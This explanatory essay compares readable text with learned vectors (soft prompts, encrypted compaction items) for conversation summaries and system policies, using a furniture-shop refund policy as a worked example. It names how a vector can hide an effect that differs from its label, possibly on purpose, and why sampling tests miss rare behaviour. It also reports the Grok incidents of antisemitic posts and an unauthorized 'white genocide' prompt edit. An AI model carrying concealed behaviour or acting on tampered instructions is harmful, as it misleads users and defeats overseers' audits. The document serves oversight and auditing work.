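Caching makes a long conversation cheaper but not shorter, so the conversation can still exceed the model's input limit. Compaction solves this by replacing the older parts. In Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the replacement is a summary that Claude writes in ordinary words. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Compaction*, gives the default instruction, which is to include anything that would help Claude continue the task, such as its current state and next steps. Developers can replace this instruction with their own, for example to have Claude preserve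 variable names.

A readable summary lets people see what the model will no longer have in its input. *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) prints two successive summaries from a Claude model handling customer-support tickets. The first includes the tracking number that one customer had reported as invalid. The second mentions the report but omits the number. A developer who needs such numbers can spot the omission and change the summarization instruction. Vectors also tend to lose details that a text mentions only once, but researchers needed purpose-built tests to discover this.

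OpenAI's interface returns an encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the compacted conversation consists of all the user's messages followed by one such item, so the user's words remain readable. The item replaces the model's replies and tool results, according to older documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*.

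An encrypted written summary would fit OpenAI's descriptions of the item at least as well as learned vectors would. OpenAI calls the result a summary. After automatic compaction, the item includes the definitions of tools that the developer added during the conversation, and the model can still call those tools, so at least part of the content must survive intact. The older documentation said the item preserved the model's "latent understanding", which might suggest vectors, but a program can encrypt text as easily as numbers, so the encryption doesn't show which one the item contains.

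OpenAI can decrypt the item and read it if it contains a written summary, but would get only numbers if it contained learned vectors. Customers can't read the item in either case, which affects anyone who has to examine what an AI agent did. A proposal for Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to other software, would make summaries optional because some systems supply a readable one and others only an encrypted result. Inspect, a model evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports both the provider's own compaction and written summaries. Evaluators who want a transcript they can read in full have a reason to choose the summaries.

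### Where developers can use soft prompts

Soft prompts are available mainly to people who run a model themselves. Hugging Face's open-source PEFT library includes prompt tuning and prefix tuning. vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), can accept embeddings in place of text.

Training a soft prompt requires the model's weights, and using one requires an interface that accepts vectors. Commercial services usually offer neither. OpenAI's compaction interface, for instance, accepts text, images and files. *IterCOMP* calls this lack of access a significant obstacle to using soft prompts with commercial models.

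Providers don't face this obstacle, because they have the weights and already store keys and values for their customers. A provider could replace its own system prompt with gist tokens, and customers might not notice. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model could do the same with a soft prompt. Reviewers can learn from public documentation what customers can use, but they can't rule out learned vectors behind the interface that way.

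### One policy as text and as a vector

Suppose a furniture shop has a 500-word policy with 20 clauses for its customer-service assistant. The shop runs Llama-3.1-8B on its own computers, so it can either put the policy in the prompt or train a vector of 4,096 numbers to imitate it, as Dong and colleagues did with system prompts. The policy has about 670 tokens, at a typical rate of four tokens for every three English words. That is twice as long as the longest prompt they tested that consisted mainly of instructions, so nobody knows how well one vector would preserve all 20 clauses.

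The shop's lawyer can read the text in a few minutes and may notice that clause 7, on refunds, breaks consumer law. With only the vector, the lawyer would have to question the assistant about every subject the policy might cover, and would find the problem only by asking about refunds. Translating the vector into words would not be a reliable substitute, because its nearest words may be arbitrary and a model's description of it may leave out clauses or invent new ones.

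When the shop extends the refund period to 60 days, a file comparison tool can highlight the one number that changed in the written policy. The old and new vectors would probably differ in nearly all 4,096 numbers, but so might two vectors trained on the same policy, since crammed vectors for one text can end up far apart. The tool can confirm that two vectors are identical, but if they differ, it can't show which clause changed.

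Editing the text takes seconds. The shop should still test the assistant, because a new sentence can affect how a model applies the others, but the other 19 clauses are still in the prompt. The vector has to be retrained, and its effect on the other 19 subjects may change. A gist model or context autoencoder could produce new vectors in one pass, but they would need the same testing. The shop could also keep the old vector and add a sentence about the 60 days. Radevski and colleagues found that vectors and written instructions work well together, but in their work both were meant to produce the same behavior, whereas here the old vector would still push the assistant towards 30 days.

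If the assistant refuses a refund on day 45, a reviewer with the written policy can test whether clause 7 is the reason by deleting it, asking the same question several times and seeing whether the refusals stop. xAI used this approach in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages. The company said it had experimented with removing parts of the instructions and traced the behaviour to particular lines, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. A vector has no lines to remove, but the reviewer could train another one on the policy without clause 7. The two vectors would also differ for reasons unrelated to the clause, so a fair comparison would need several of each.

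Publishing the text lets outsiders do some of this work. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its Claude apps, so readers can see what changed between versions. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorized edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which is a description of how its models should behave rather than a system prompt. Critics can point to a passage in it and show that a model acts differently. Publication doesn't prove that a deployed model receives the published text.

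The shop could also publish its vector. Anyone with a copy of Llama-3.1-8B could then test it, whereas people can't test a published prompt if they don't have access to the model. But a customer who wanted to complain about the refund policy could not cite a clause from the vector.

The text is also easier to move to a new model. The shop can paste it into the new prompt and test the result, though the new model may handle some clauses differently. The shop would have to retrain a soft prompt, which requires the original policy or training examples. Providers can retire commercial models quickly. OpenAI, for example, has announced that it will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. The shop can keep its copy of Llama indefinitely, but that ties it to a model from 2024.

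Judging roughly from Anthropic's prices, a commercial customer would save little by replacing such a policy with a vector. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so sending 670 tokens in each of a million requests costs $5,360. Reading them from the cache costs $134, plus a little for storage. Compared with caching, even a vector that took up no space could save only slightly more than $134 per million requests. A company that runs its own model has different costs, but Mu and colleagues also measured only a small gain in speed over ordinary caching.

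### When a vector's effect differs from its stated purpose

A soft prompt file usually comes with a name or description, such as "polite customer service". Reviewers can't confirm from the vector's numbers that the description is accurate. It can be wrong by accident, for example because the training examples shared a habit that nobody noticed, or on purpose, because someone wanted to hide the vector's real effect. The risk is greatest for people who use a vector that someone else trained.

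One reply is that reviewers can test behaviour directly, and should do so whether the instruction is text or a vector. Tests work well for common behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *f* of requests, the probability that *n* random tests all miss it is

$$(1 - f)^n.$$

If a behaviour affects one request in 10,000, a thousand tests have a 90% chance of missing it, but an assistant with a million requests a month would show it about 100 times in that month. Testers can do better if they know which unusual cases to try. They can find many of these in a written policy. For example, if a clause covers customers who mention a lawyer, testers can try mentioning one. They can't get such hints from a vector. Even a written policy won't reveal unusual behaviour that comes from the model's weights.

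The shop could also keep the written policy and check the vector against it. With a gist model or context autoencoder, a reviewer can run the policy through the same compressor and see whether it produces the same vectors, apart from small rounding differences. This would catch a substituted vector, but it can't show that the compressor preserves every clause. To test that, the shop could write 25 questions about each of its 20 clauses and compare the assistant's answers when it is given the text with its answers when it is given the vector.

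This check finds missing rules better than added ones. If the shop's vector had picked up an extra habit, as Dong and colleagues' vector for Harry Potter dialogues probably did, reviewers would have no clause on which to base a question that would reveal it. They also can't run the check on vectors trained only on examples.

Defenders of vectors can point out that readable text doesn't guarantee the expected behaviour either. In Radevski and colleagues' tests, models often failed to meet several simple written requirements at once. Words can also affect a model in ways people don't expect, as machine-only synonyms do. Reading a policy therefore can't replace testing the assistant.

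A written prompt still records what the company asked for, even when the model does something else. Suppose an assistant refuses a refund on day 45. If the written policy allows 60 days, the model has made a mistake, but if it allows 30, the model has followed the policy and the customer's complaint is with the company. A reviewer who has only a learned vector can't tell which of these happened. Written prompts also let people object to an unfair rule before the assistant has applied it to anyone.
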